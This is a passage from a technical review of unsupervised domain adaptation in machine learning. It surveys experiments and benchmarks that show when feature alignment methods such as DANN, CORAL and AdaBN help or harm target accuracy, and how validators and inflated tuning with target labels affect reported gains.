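Classification can need more data than matching when the class boundary is complicated. Suppose the source is a normal distribution in 20 dimensions with mean 0 and unit variance, and the target differs only by a small change in the mean. The signs of the 20 coordinates divide the space into $2^{20}$ regions, all equally likely in the source, and each region is randomly assigned one of two labels. A learner who knows the form of the distributions can match them by estimating the change in the 20 means, and 2,000 inputs from each distribution are enough to estimate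 it to within a distance of about 0.14. To classify with a source error of 5%, the learner has to see examples from about 90% of the regions and guess the labels of the rest, which takes about 2.4 million labelled examples.

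## Controlled experiments in which matching was forced

The examples and proofs so far show that matching can raise the target error, but a network trained by gradient descent might avoid the bad solutions. To check, researchers create a shift, for instance by deleting images of some classes, and compare training with and without matching. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2022 and use small images, often of digits.

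### Changing only the class proportions

Siry, Hémadou and colleagues (2021), in *On the inductive biases of deep domain adaptation*, used MNIST as both source and target. Each digit made up 10% of the source and between 5% and 20% of the target. The images looked the same in both, so no alignment was needed. A network trained without alignment classified 99% of the target correctly, while one aligned with DANN classified only 67% correctly. Associative domain adaptation, a looser form of alignment that assumes each class forms a cluster, reached 97%.

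With these class shares, perfect alignment can account for at most 30 percentage points of error in a classifier that makes no errors on the source data. DANN's error was 33%, so at least three points had another cause. Siry and colleagues report one figure per method and give no range over repeated runs.

Zhao and colleagues tracked DANN's accuracy during training on four source and target pairs from MNIST, USPS and SVHN, a collection of house numbers cropped from street photographs. They converted every image to 16 by 16 pixels in greyscale. Target accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually fell, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. The three collections contain the digits in different proportions, so the fall is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' lower bound on the error. But no run used equal proportions for comparison, and DANN could also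 have begun to match source digits with the wrong target digits.

They then made the proportions more unequal. In one test they removed 70% of the digits 0 to 4 from MNIST and kept USPS complete, so those five digits made up only about 23% of the source. If all ten digits were equally common in the target, a classifier with perfect alignment and no source error would misclassify at least 27% of the target. In another test they used only zeros and ones and removed 70% of the zeros from the source. Averaged over five runs, accuracy fell more sharply in both tests. This supports their explanation, although they also switched to more powerful networks.

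### Digits matched to the wrong digits

Matching can swap the classes even when the class proportions are equal. Vega and Greiner (2022), in *Domain-shift adaptation via linear transformations*, looked for such swaps using MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, with one task for each of the 45 pairs of digits. A network trained on MNIST turned each image into 20 numbers. For each pair, Vega and Greiner reduced the 20 numbers to five dimensions and gave source and target the same mean and covariance. They then searched for the rotation or reflection of the target that gave the lowest maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) from the source, and trained a logistic regression on the MNIST labels.

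The search is necessary because features with mean 0, unit variance and no correlations keep these properties after any rotation or reflection. If the two digits form two clusters, a half-turn can put each cluster where the other should be. In a simulation with two-dimensional features, the MMD had four local minima. The lowest was the correct alignment, but a gradient search can stop at any of them.

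On the real digits, alignment greatly improved accuracy for some pairs and reduced it for others. In the worst cases, which Vega and Greiner call "anti-alignment", alignment mapped the target digits onto the wrong source digits.

Labels for 10% of the USPS images prevented the swaps. Vega and Greiner ran the search from several starting points, trained a classifier on each result, and kept the one with the fewest errors on the labelled images. For 2 against 7, which the unsupervised method had misaligned, accuracy was 6 points higher than without adaptation. The largest gain for any pair was 48 points. With 13 dimensions instead of five, the unsupervised method did much worse, while the version with labels improved accuracy on 12 pairs, left it unchanged on 31 and lowered it slightly on two.

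Choosing between two ways of pairing the classes takes few labels. If a classifier is right on 95% of the target under one pairing and 5% under the other, choosing the pairing that is right on most of three labelled images gives the better one 99% of the time. Ten digits can be paired in 3.6 million ways, but a classifier that gets most digits right rules out nearly all of them.

### Why a flexible extractor makes matching a weak constraint

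Vega and Greiner allowed only linear maps, but a deep network can rearrange its inputs much more freely. Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, analyse an extractor that can compute any function, when the source and target have no inputs in common. Suppose class 1 makes up half of the source and half of the target. The extractor can then match any half of the target with the source inputs of class 1, and the rest with the other source inputs. As in the example with reversed labels, the match is perfect and the source error is zero, but here the target error can be anything from 0 to 100%, depending on which half of the target the extractor matches with class 1.

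This also weakens the usual argument for alignment, that matching lowers the discrepancy in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. The discrepancy is zero for any single extractor that matches the features, but the learner also chooses the extractor. Two extractors that select opposite halves of the target lead to classifiers that agree on every source input and disagree on every target input. The discrepancy over all classifiers that satisfy the matching condition is therefore still 2, its maximum.

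Real networks can't compute every function, so Shu and colleagues also ran an experiment. They trained DANN from MNIST to SVHN several times, attaching the domain classifier to a different layer each time. The closer this layer is to the output, the more of the network can help match the features. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Layers before the last | Estimated divergence | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
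|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.644 | 99.0 | 52.5 |
| 6 | 0.486 | 99.2 | 60.3 |
| 5 | 0.235 | 99.3 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 97.0 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.036 | 94.8 | 33.8 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 98.6 | 35.0 |

The table omits two layers where training was unstable. Ordinary training reached 40.9% accuracy on the target. A moderate match improved on that by as much as 19 points, but a nearly perfect match did not improve on it. Source accuracy stayed high, so it was of little use for detecting this failure. The divergence figures are lower bounds from a logistic regression.

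To rule out bad matches, Shu and colleagues assumed that the inputs form clusters and that each cluster belongs to one class. The boundary between classes should then run through regions with few inputs. Their first method, VADA, adds two penalties to domain-adversarial training. One is the average entropy of the predictions on the target,

$$L_c=-E_T\left[\sum_y p(y\mid x)\ln p(y\mid x)\right],$$

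where $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the network gives to label $y$. It is low when the network makes confident predictions. The other penalty measures how much a small change to an input can change the prediction. Without it, the network could make confident predictions on all the training images while the boundary still passed very close to them.

The second method, DIRT-T, starts from the trained VADA network and drops both the source data and the domain classifier. It continues to reduce the two penalties on the target data and limits how much the predictions can change at each step. Shu and colleagues drop the source data because the best classifier for both distributions together may not be the best one for the target.

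| Method, MNIST → SVHN | Target accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 40.9 |
| DANN | 60.6 |
| DANN with the entropy penalty | 66.8 |
| VADA (both penalties) | 73.3 |
| DIRT-T | 76.5 |

All five results use instance normalization, which standardizes the brightness and contrast of each image's colour channels. Without it, ordinary training reached 27.9% and DIRT-T 54.5%. *Virtual Mixup Training for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2019) later combined DIRT-T with a different first stage and reported 88.1% and 95.1% in two set-ups.

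Much of the improvement doesn't depend on matching. Shu and colleagues tuned the weight of each term for each task, and they set the matching term's weight to zero for three tasks. One of these uses STL-10 as the source and CIFAR-10 as the target, both collections of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Ordinary training reached 62.6%, DANN 62.7%, and VADA without matching 71.4%.

The cluster assumption doesn't determine which class each cluster belongs to, either. A network that confidently labels every 1 in the target as a 7 and every 7 as a 1 satisfies both penalties. When Shu and colleagues left out instance normalization on MNIST → SVHN, the entropy penalty quickly led to a degenerate solution, so they had to remove that penalty from the first stage.

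### Where alignment clearly helped

Shu and colleagues also compared their own version of DANN with ordinary training on seven pairs of image collections, using instance normalization throughout. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Source → target | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 59.9 | 94.6 |
| MNIST → SVHN | 40.9 | 60.6 |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 86.2 | 97.5 |
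| Synthetic digits → SVHN | 88.6 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 → STL-10 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| SVHN → MNIST | 82.4 | 68.3 |

The three large gains came on tasks where the classes stayed the same but their appearance changed, for instance through new backgrounds or a switch from drawn to photographed signs. On MNIST-M, matching produced nearly all of the gain, and VADA's extra penalties added only about one point. However, Shu and colleagues tuned their methods with 1,000 labelled target images per task, although unsupervised domain adaptation is supposed to work without target labels.

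Siry and colleagues found that success also depends on parts of the network that have nothing to do with matching. Examples are batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard mean and variance, and global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions in the image. The table again gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Target, with MNIST as the source | Network | Ordinary training | DANN |
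|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST with inverted colours | With batch normalization | 50 | 95 |
| | Without it | 5 | 4 |
| Shifted, scaled and rotated MNIST | With global average pooling | 80 | 95 |
| | Without it | 51 | 48 |
| MNIST-M | Pretrained on photographs | 60 | 99 |
| | Not pretrained | 17 | 63 |
| SVHN | Pretrained on photographs | 25 | 15 |
| | Not pretrained | 7 | 10 |

In most of these tests, DANN helped when the network already classified at least half of the target images correctly, and had little effect or did some harm when it didn't. This is plausibly because alignment moves each target digit towards the source digit it already resembles most. However, DANN raised accuracy from a very low level on MNIST-M without pretraining. Randomly recolouring the MNIST training images raised DANN's accuracy on SVHN from 15% to 60%, so most of the success came from changing the source images.

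High accuracy before alignment doesn't guarantee that alignment will help. On SVHN → MNIST, DANN lowered accuracy by 14 points in Shu and colleagues' test but raised it by 5 in Siry and colleagues' test, which used a pretrained network. Ordinary training reached 82% or 83% in both. The result depends on the network and training procedure as well as the shift, so a single comparison can't establish whether alignment suits a given pair of datasets.

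### Importance weights in long training

Reweighting doesn't move features, so it can't swap the classes. But in deep networks, the weights may have almost no effect. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 CIFAR-10 images of each. They gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other and trained for 1,000 passes through the data. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network labelled as dogs. By the end, most weightings gave about the same result as no weighting.

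The networks also agreed on individual images. On average, 82% of the 17 weightings gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of runs that differed only in their random starting point. (The first figure uses a majority vote of nine runs for each weighting, which probably raises it.)

A linear classifier shows why the effect fades. Suppose it classifies an example correctly, the example lies at distance $m$ from the boundary, and the classifier multiplies distances by $s$ to get its scores. With weight $w$, the usual logistic loss is approximately

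$$w\,e^{-sm}=e^{-s\left(m-\frac{\ln w}{s}\right)}.$$

A weight of 256 therefore has the same effect as moving the example closer to the boundary by $\ln 256/s$, or about $5.5/s$. Once the classifier separates all the training examples, it can lower the loss further by increasing $s$. This distance then shrinks towards zero, so the final boundary depends on where the examples are and not on their weights. Earlier work had proved this for linear networks, and Byrd and Lipton's experiments extended it to ordinary deep ones.

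They found the same pattern when they trained BERT, a language model, to recognize paraphrases. Engineers usually train BERT on such a task for three or four passes through the training data, but with extreme weights its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle. In another test, they used weights to correct for label shift across all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The weights improved accuracy at first, but the benefit faded as training continued.

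An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters and so limits $s$, preserved part of the effect, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. Removing examples of one class did change the predictions, and giving the remaining examples more weight didn't reverse that change. Byrd and Lipton chose all these weights themselves, so the results can't be due to errors in estimating them.

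Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, formally explained why the effect of the weights fades. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), their theory also implies that weights can still matter when training stops after a limited number of steps. Stopping early or adding an L2 penalty can therefore preserve a correction, but its strength then depends on the stopping point or the size of the penalty, which are unrelated to the shift.

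### Adjusting feature statistics after training

Adaptive batch normalization, or AdaBN, is a form of matching that requires much less computation and leaves the trained network's parameters unchanged. Each batch normalization layer stores the mean and variance of its features from training. AdaBN replaces these with the mean and variance computed on the target data.

Burns and Steinhardt (2021), in *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness*, tested AdaBN on CIFAR-10, the much larger photograph collection ImageNet, and a smaller version of ImageNet called TinyImageNet. Datasets with names ending in "-C" are copies to which researchers added 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortion. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

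| Test images | Change from the training images | Original network | AdaBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruptions | 72.3 | 83.6 |
| TinyImageNet-C | Corruptions | 24.7 | 40.1 |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions | 38.1 | 46.9 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Different texture and style | 7.1 | 10.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, same collection procedure | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.8 | 92.8 |
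| CIFAR-10 | Wide black border | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| TinyImageNet | Wide black border | 22.6 | 11.8 |

AdaBN exactly reverses a shift that multiplies a feature by one constant and adds another, if both constants are the same for every image and every position. Burns and Steinhardt argue that many corruptions act roughly like this. A black border, however, changes only the edge of the image. AdaBN averages over the whole image, so it also rescales the centre, where the feature values were already right.

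Matching can also raise the error when class proportions differ between source and target. In Burns and Steinhardt's example, a single feature follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean −2 for one class and 2 for the other. The classes are equally common in the source, and the boundary is at 0. If the lower class makes up 7/8 of the target, the target mean is −1.5. Shifting the target to match the source mean of 0 moves the lower class's mean from −2 to −0.5, which raises the error from about 2% to 27%.

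Applying AdaBN to CIFAR-10-C images from only one class reduced accuracy to below 50%. Adjusting only the first 21 of the 37 normalization layers kept accuracy high. These early layers mostly detect edges and colours, which differ less between classes.

Accuracy fell on unchanged CIFAR-10 images because the training procedure randomly crops images. Burns and Steinhardt eliminated this drop by cropping the target images in the same way when they computed the new statistics. This also raised accuracy on ImageNetV2 to 63.8%, just above the original network's, but lowered it on ImageNet-C from 46.9% to 43.3%.

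### From constructed shifts to natural ones

AdaBN gained 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but lost 2.3 on ImageNetV2, although both test networks trained on ImageNet. Burns and Steinhardt cite similar results for ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, where AdaBN helped little and more than the style or texture of the images changes. Success on artificial corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a method will handle new photographs.

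Siry and colleagues turned one pixel grey in each CIFAR-10 image, at one of ten positions, and used the position as the label. In the source data, each position always appeared with the same kind of object, while in the target data the two were unrelated. Pretraining on photographs, which helped in most of their other tests, lowered target accuracy here because it biased the model towards the object rather than the pixel. They designed the shift to produce this failure, so the result doesn't indicate how often pretraining does harm in practice.

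A constructed shift can isolate a cause. On the imbalanced MNIST target, DANN was 32 points less accurate than ordinary training, and only the class proportions differed between source and target. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the images, the mix of patients and the doctors' labelling habits may all change at once, and a drop in accuracy doesn't show which change caused it.

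## Benchmark comparisons on shifts that arose naturally

The differences between two hospitals' tissue slides arise naturally, so researchers can't know in advance how much is covariate shift, label shift or concept shift. They can still run several methods on the slides under the same conditions and see which makes the fewest errors on the target data. A shift benchmark is a collection of datasets with fixed rules for such comparisons.

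### What a benchmark holds fixed

In a fair comparison, every method gets the same training and test examples, the same network and the same tuning budget. Tuning means choosing hyperparameters, the settings not learned in training, such as the learning rate or the weight $\lambda$ of the alignment term. An unequal budget can create a gain by chance alone. Suppose two methods are equally good, and the target accuracy of each run follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. On average, the best of 20 runs then exceeds the mean by about 1.9 points, and the best of 100 by about 2.5. Comparing the best of 100 runs of a new method, selected by target accuracy, with a single run of ordinary training will therefore usually show a gain, even if the new method has no advantage.

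The network and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images, such as crops and colour shifts) can matter as much as the training method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports results for ordinary training with careful tuning, strong augmentation and a larger network than most earlier work had used. Accuracy reached 85.7% on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and 67.5% on Office-Home, which shows everyday objects in four styles. The best published results for specialized methods were 84.5% and 65.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz add that the same improvements might also help the specialized methods, so a fair comparison requires rerunning all the methods under the same conditions.

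### Several sources and no target data

DomainBed is a benchmark for domain generalization, where no target data is available during training. Researchers using alignment methods can therefore only match the source domains with each other and hope that the target will match them too, so DomainBed tests source-to-target matching only indirectly.

For each dataset, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one domain and trained on the rest. They tried 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and kept the one with the highest accuracy on held-out images from the training domains. They repeated the whole study three times and trained 45,900 networks. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the hidden domain for the five datasets that don't come from MNIST. VLCS combines four photograph collections, Terra Incognita contains photographs of animals taken by automatic cameras in different places,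 and DomainNet contains images of objects in styles from photographs to sketches. C-DANN is a version of DANN that aligns each class separately.

| Method | VLCS | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 | 47.2 | 41.2 | 63.8 |
| CORAL | 77.7 | 86.0 | 68.6 | 46.4 | 41.8 | 64.1 |
| MMD | 76.7 | 85.0 | 67.7 | 49.3 | 39.4 | 63.6 |
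| DANN | 78.7 | 84.6 | 65.4 | 48.4 | 38.4 | 63.1 |
| C-DANN | 78.2 | 82.8 | 65.6 | 47.6 | 38.9 | 62.6 |

CORAL did slightly better than ordinary training, and the other alignment methods did slightly worse. C-DANN came last, even though labels for all the sources let it match features within each class without pseudo-labels. The full benchmark also covers four methods that don't align features. None of the eight alternatives beat ordinary training by more than one point on average under any of three rules for choosing hyperparameters.

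### Hospital slides, satellite images and other field data

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) tested matching with target data. WILDS is a collection of datasets from applications such as pathology and wildlife monitoring, and the extension adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of them. Sagawa and colleagues tuned every method on labelled data from a third domain, such as a hospital that is neither source nor target. This keeps target labels out of the tuning, but a user would need labels from a third domain to do the same.

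They compared CORAL and DANN with three self-training methods (Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and Noisy Student) and with SwAV. In self-training, a model learns from its own pseudo-labels. SwAV pretrains the network on unlabelled images before it is trained on labelled ones. The table gives target performance. The measure differs between rows (accuracy for slides, worst-region accuracy for land use, a correlation times 100 for wealth), but higher is always better. A dash means there is no result.

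| Task and target | Ordinary training | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | SwAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides, new hospital | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use in satellite images, later years | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animal species, new camera sites | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
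| Wealth from satellite images, new countries | 49 | 36 | 33 | – | 30 | 42 | 45 |
| Wheat heads in field photographs, new fields | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| Activity of molecules, new structures | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments, worst demographic group | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | – |
| Product reviews, new users | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | – |

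CORAL and DANN scored below ordinary training in all twelve comparisons. Some of these differences, especially for land use, are small enough to be noise. On the slides, the standard deviation between runs was 7.4 points for ordinary training and 9.2 for DANN, but DANN's average accuracy was 13.6 points lower. For the animal images, the unlabelled data came from extra camera sites and not from the target, so alignment could not match the target directly.

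The alternatives did better on only two of the eight tasks, slides and land use, where Noisy Student and SwAV clearly helped. SwAV also reduced the standard deviation on slides to 2.0 points. On the two text datasets, continued pretraining of a language model on unlabelled text didn't help. For land use, training with true labels for the additional images reached 58.7%, so those images contained much more useful information than any method extracted without labels.

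The slides also show why methods must be compared using the same augmentation. Random colour changes, which imitate the differences in staining between hospitals, raised ordinary training from 70.8% to 82.0%. CORAL reached 77.9% with the same augmentation, about four points lower. It would have appeared about seven points better if compared with ordinary training without augmentation.

To check that their implementations worked, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on a standard DomainNet task, where the shift is from photographs to sketches. All except CORAL beat ordinary training, so DANN's poor results in the table can't simply be due to a faulty implementation. It is harder to tell why DANN helped with sketches and not with slides, because the two tasks differ in many ways.

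### Changing the class proportions

Most standard adaptation benchmarks have similar class shares in source and target, so alignment methods avoid the errors that unequal shares would force. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) takes 56 source and target pairs from 14 datasets of images, text and tables, and artificially varies the target's class shares. The differences in how each class looks in source and target are mostly natural.

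For each target, Garg and colleagues drew new class shares at random around the original ones, with a parameter $\alpha$ controlling the spread. If a class makes up half of the original target, its new share has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points at $\alpha=10$ and 41 points at $\alpha=0.5$. This produced 560 source-target pairs, on which they compared 13 methods, training more than 30,000 models. They chose hyperparameters and stopping points by accuracy on held-out source data.

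When the class shares changed little or not at all, adaptation often improved on ordinary training. At $\alpha=0.5$, all the adaptation methods except Noisy Student did worse than ordinary training. These included self-training and adjusted normalization statistics as well as domain-adversarial training, so the problem isn't specific to feature alignment.

Garg and colleagues then added two corrections that work with almost any method:

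1. Before each pass through the data, resample the source so that all classes are equally common, and do the same for the target using pseudo-labels.
2. After training, estimate the target's class shares, multiply the classifier's probability for each class by its estimated share, and rescale the results to add up to 1.

For example, suppose a classifier trained on balanced classes gives an image a probability of 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", and the target data is an estimated 25% cats and 75% dogs. Multiplying each probability by its class's estimated share gives 0.15 and 0.30. Rescaled to sum to 1, these become 1/3 and 2/3, so the prediction changes from "cat" to "dog".

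The corrections often raised accuracy by 2 to 10 points when class shares changed a lot, but changed it by less than half a point when the shares stayed the same. With both corrections, a conditional version of DANN gave the best overall results on tabular data. FixMatch did best on images, and ordinary training with only the second correction did best on text.

DANN with estimated class weights, the method of Tachet des Combes and colleagues, also beat plain DANN here, but it often did worse than ordinary training when the class shares changed severely. The earlier results for that method used the best test accuracy reached during training, which can't be identified without target labels.

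### How tuning on target labels inflated published gains

Using target labels to choose models was common. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2021), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, examined 49 papers from leading conferences between 2015 and 2021, 35 of which had official code. In 30 of those, the code chose models by their accuracy on the full set of target labels, and in three more it used target labels in part. Six papers reported choosing models by reverse validation, importance-weighted cross-validation or deep embedded validation, which need no target labels, but the code for five of them used the labels.

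Office-31 contains photographs of office objects from an online shop, a webcam and a digital camera. In papers from 2021, the best method beat DANN by an average of 15.7 points on the Office-31 task where that gap was widest, and beat ordinary training by 26.5 points on the task where that gap was widest. Musgrave and colleagues reran methods from 20 papers, using the same network for all of them and 100 random hyperparameter settings for each. They still used target labels to choose the settings. The widest gaps fell to 5.6 points over DANN and 16.4 over ordinary training.

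Some of the earlier baselines had therefore been too weak. The rerun also used less training data and measured accuracy on held-out target images, so the two sets of figures aren't fully comparable. The table gives target accuracy in per cent for selected methods, both averaged over the six Office-31 tasks and for two individual tasks. MCC, the best method that doesn't include DANN, discourages predictions that confuse one class with another.

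| Method | Average | Shop → webcam | Webcam → shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| CORAL | 83.2 | 84.2 | 70.6 |
| MMD | 85.1 | 86.0 | 71.7 |
| DANN | 86.7 | 91.7 | 73.5 |
| MCC | 87.9 | 91.5 | 75.5 |
| MCC with DANN | 88.7 | 93.8 | 76.1 |

Alignment methods clearly do best here. DANN gained 5.4 points on average over ordinary training and beat many newer methods. But nearly all of that gain disappears when the webcam is the source and the shop is the target, and CORAL and MMD do worse than ordinary training in that direction. All these figures are for the case where the user has target labels for choosing hyperparameters.

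### Choosing a model without target labels

Without target labels, the user needs a validator, a rule that uses source data and unlabelled target data to score each trained model. The user keeps the model with the best score. Each validator in the table relies on a different sign of accuracy.

| Validator | What it measures | What can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | Accuracy on held-out source data | A model can be good on the source and bad on the target |
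| Entropy | How uncertain the target predictions are | A model can confidently give every input the same label |
| Information maximization | Whether target predictions are confident and also spread over the classes | Confident, varied predictions can be wrong |
| Deep embedded validation (DEV) | Source loss, weighted by density ratios from a domain classifier | The weights can be inaccurate |
| Soft neighbourhood density (SND) | How many close neighbours each target feature has | All features can collapse into one cluster |
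| ClassAMI | How well predicted labels agree with clusters in the target features | Clusters need not correspond to classes |

Choosing $\lambda$ with DEV requires estimating density ratios, so a user who aligns features to avoid estimating them faces the difficulties of reweighting again. DEV also corrects its estimate with a term that divides by the variance of the weights, so its score can become extremely large when the weights are nearly equal.

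None of these validators reliably detects swapped classes. A swap leaves the target predictions exactly as confident, as varied and as well clustered as before, so the entropy, information maximization, SND and ClassAMI scores don't change. Source accuracy doesn't change either. If the features match perfectly, a domain classifier using them gives every source example the same weight, which reduces DEV to the ordinary source loss.

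In *Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2022) tested 35 variants of such validators on a million saved models from ten methods and 31 tasks. They measured how closely each validator's ranking of the models matched the ranking by target accuracy, giving extra weight to models that ranked high in either. Source accuracy did best on average for six of the ten methods and on two of the four groups of datasets, Office-31 and Office-Home. It did poorly on MNIST → MNIST-M and DomainNet, and SND did worst throughout. On one Office-Home task, models with target accuracies from 40% to 70% received almost the same entropy score.

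Musgrave and colleagues concluded in 2021, from tests of information maximization, DEV and SND, that poor model selection can affect results more than the differences between methods do. Garg and colleagues measured this effect for one such decision, when to stop training. Stopping by source accuracy instead of target accuracy made a difference of about 2 points on images and 8 on tabular data.

In DomainBed, choosing hyperparameters with target labels raised the average accuracy of ordinary training over all seven datasets from 67.0% to 68.9%. Most of the gain came from Terra Incognita, where accuracy rose from 47.2% to 52.7%, and from Colored MNIST, where the relation between colour and label changes in the target domain.

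Some newer benchmarks treat the validator as part of the method. *SKADA-Bench* (2024) compares adaptation methods on several kinds of data using validators that need no target labels, and separately reports results for selection with those labels.

### Estimating accuracy on the target

A validator only has to rank models, but a user also wants to know whether the chosen model is good enough to deploy. The discrepancy in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is too pessimistic for this, because it guards against every pair of classifiers. Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, build on a narrower measure that Rosenfeld and Garg introduced in 2023, the disagreement discrepancy. It starts from one trained classifier $h$ and trains a second one, the critic $h'$, to agree with $h$ on the source and disagree with it on the target. If source and target share a labelling rule, and that rule's disagreement with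 $h$ grows no more from source to target than the critic's does, then with high probability

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le\hat\varepsilon_S(h)+\Big[\hat{\Pr}_T(h\ne h')-\hat{\Pr}_S(h\ne h')\Big]+\text{sampling term},$$

where the hats mark shares measured on the samples. Suppose $h$ errs on 5% of the source, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of the source and 30% of the target. With 10,000 inputs from each and a confidence of 95%, the sampling term is about 2.7 points, so the target error is at most about 36%.

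Mishra and Liu point out that where source and target overlap, this objective requires the critic to both agree and disagree with $h$ on similar inputs. They train a domain classifier and weight disagreement on each target input by the classifier's probability that the input comes from the target, so the critic agrees with $h$ more often in the overlap. On several real datasets, this gave tighter bounds that still held reliably.

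Feature alignment can make this kind of estimate wrong. If the critic uses perfectly aligned features, it must disagree with $h$ equally often on the source and the target, so the bracket is zero. In Zhao and colleagues' example with reversed labels, the estimated target error would then be 0% while the true error is 100%. The assumption about the critic fails there, but the learner can't detect this from unlabelled data. A critic that uses the raw inputs avoids this problem.

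A different approach uses a second model trained on much broader data. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the classifier's predictions with those of CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. The method rescales CLIP's predictions to make its confidence comparable with the classifier's, then averages the two models' predictions, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident. The estimated error is the share of target inputs on which the classifier's agreement with this average falls below a threshold set on labelled source data.

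The estimates were off by 6.53 percentage points on average, compared with 6.72 for the next best method. The error rose to 7.32 points when another model replaced CLIP. Li and colleagues don't include the disagreement discrepancy in their comparison.

An average error of 6.5 points is larger than most of the differences between methods in DomainBed. Labelling just 25 randomly chosen target images gives a similar error: if a classifier is right on 80% of the target, its accuracy on those 25 images differs from its true accuracy by about 6.4 points on average.

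### Alignment on physical simulations

Newer results from engineering simulation are more favourable to alignment. *SIMSHIFT* (Setinek, Galletti and colleagues, 2026) tests networks that replace slow simulations. The network takes a design as input, such as the thickness of a steel slab and the gap between two rollers, and predicts quantities such as strain at every point. The task is regression, but the setting is otherwise the same. The source contains designs with full simulation results, and the target contains designs from a different range without results.

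The type of shift is known here, unlike in most benchmarks. The simulation's equations are the same everywhere, so only the input distribution changes. The training and test ranges don't overlap, so reweighting the training examples can't make up for the missing designs.

Setinek and colleagues used 1,508 training runs to compare four alignment methods and several ways of choosing $\lambda$. Alignment reduced the average target error for every network on all four datasets. For each dataset, the table shows the network with the lowest target error after alignment. The error is a normalized root-mean-square error, for which 0 is perfect.

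| Simulation | Source error, without → with alignment | Target error, without → with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling of steel | 0.024 → 0.020 | 0.261 → 0.199 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.067 → 0.053 | 0.072 → 0.055 |
| Electric motor | 0.059 → 0.044 | 0.057 → 0.043 |
| Heatsink | 0.428 → 0.315 | 0.490 → 0.365 |

The target error fell by about a quarter in every row, but in three of the four the source error fell by nearly as large a share. Matching the target should not by itself make a network more accurate on the source, so part of the gain may come from a general effect of the extra term, such as less overfitting. A comparison with another penalty of similar strength would help separate this effect from the effect of matching.

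The results also list the best combination of alignment method and validator for each network, but identifying it requires simulation results from the target. A user who had to choose one combination in advance could do worse, since no method or validator was consistently best.

The average also hides some increases in error. In sheet metal forming, engineers care about the stress along a line through the middle of the sheet. For the network in the table, alignment raised the error on this stress from 0.032 to 0.132, even though the average error over all quantities fell.

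### Averages over shifts of unknown type

Many of the image scores from 2020 to 2023 come from ResNet-50, a 2015 network design, and others of similar age. Alignment may help stronger networks less. *UDA-Bench* (2024) reports that the benefits of adaptation shrink as the network improves, and that current methods make poor use of additional unlabelled data. Alignment has still won on some Office-31 tasks, on sketches from DomainNet, on tabular data with corrected class shares and on physical simulations, but it lost on hospital slides and wealth maps.

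An average over such datasets describes none of them well. DANN gained 5.4 points on Office-31 and lost 13.6 on the slides, so its average is a loss of about 4 points, which is far from either result. Including more photograph-to-sketch tasks would raise the average for alignment methods, and including more hospitals might lower it. Sagawa and colleagues also used datasets on which ordinary training loses a lot of accuracy on the target, so WILDS can't show how often shifts in practice need correction.

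Benchmark results can refute a claim that one method is better in general, as the WILDS results for CORAL and DANN do for alignment methods. They are less useful to someone with a new dataset, who usually can't tell which of the tested shifts it resembles. RLSbench helps more here because Garg and colleagues varied the class shares separately. For example, a clinic that expects a disease to become much rarer has good reason to correct for class shares before aligning any features.

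## Observations of systems in use

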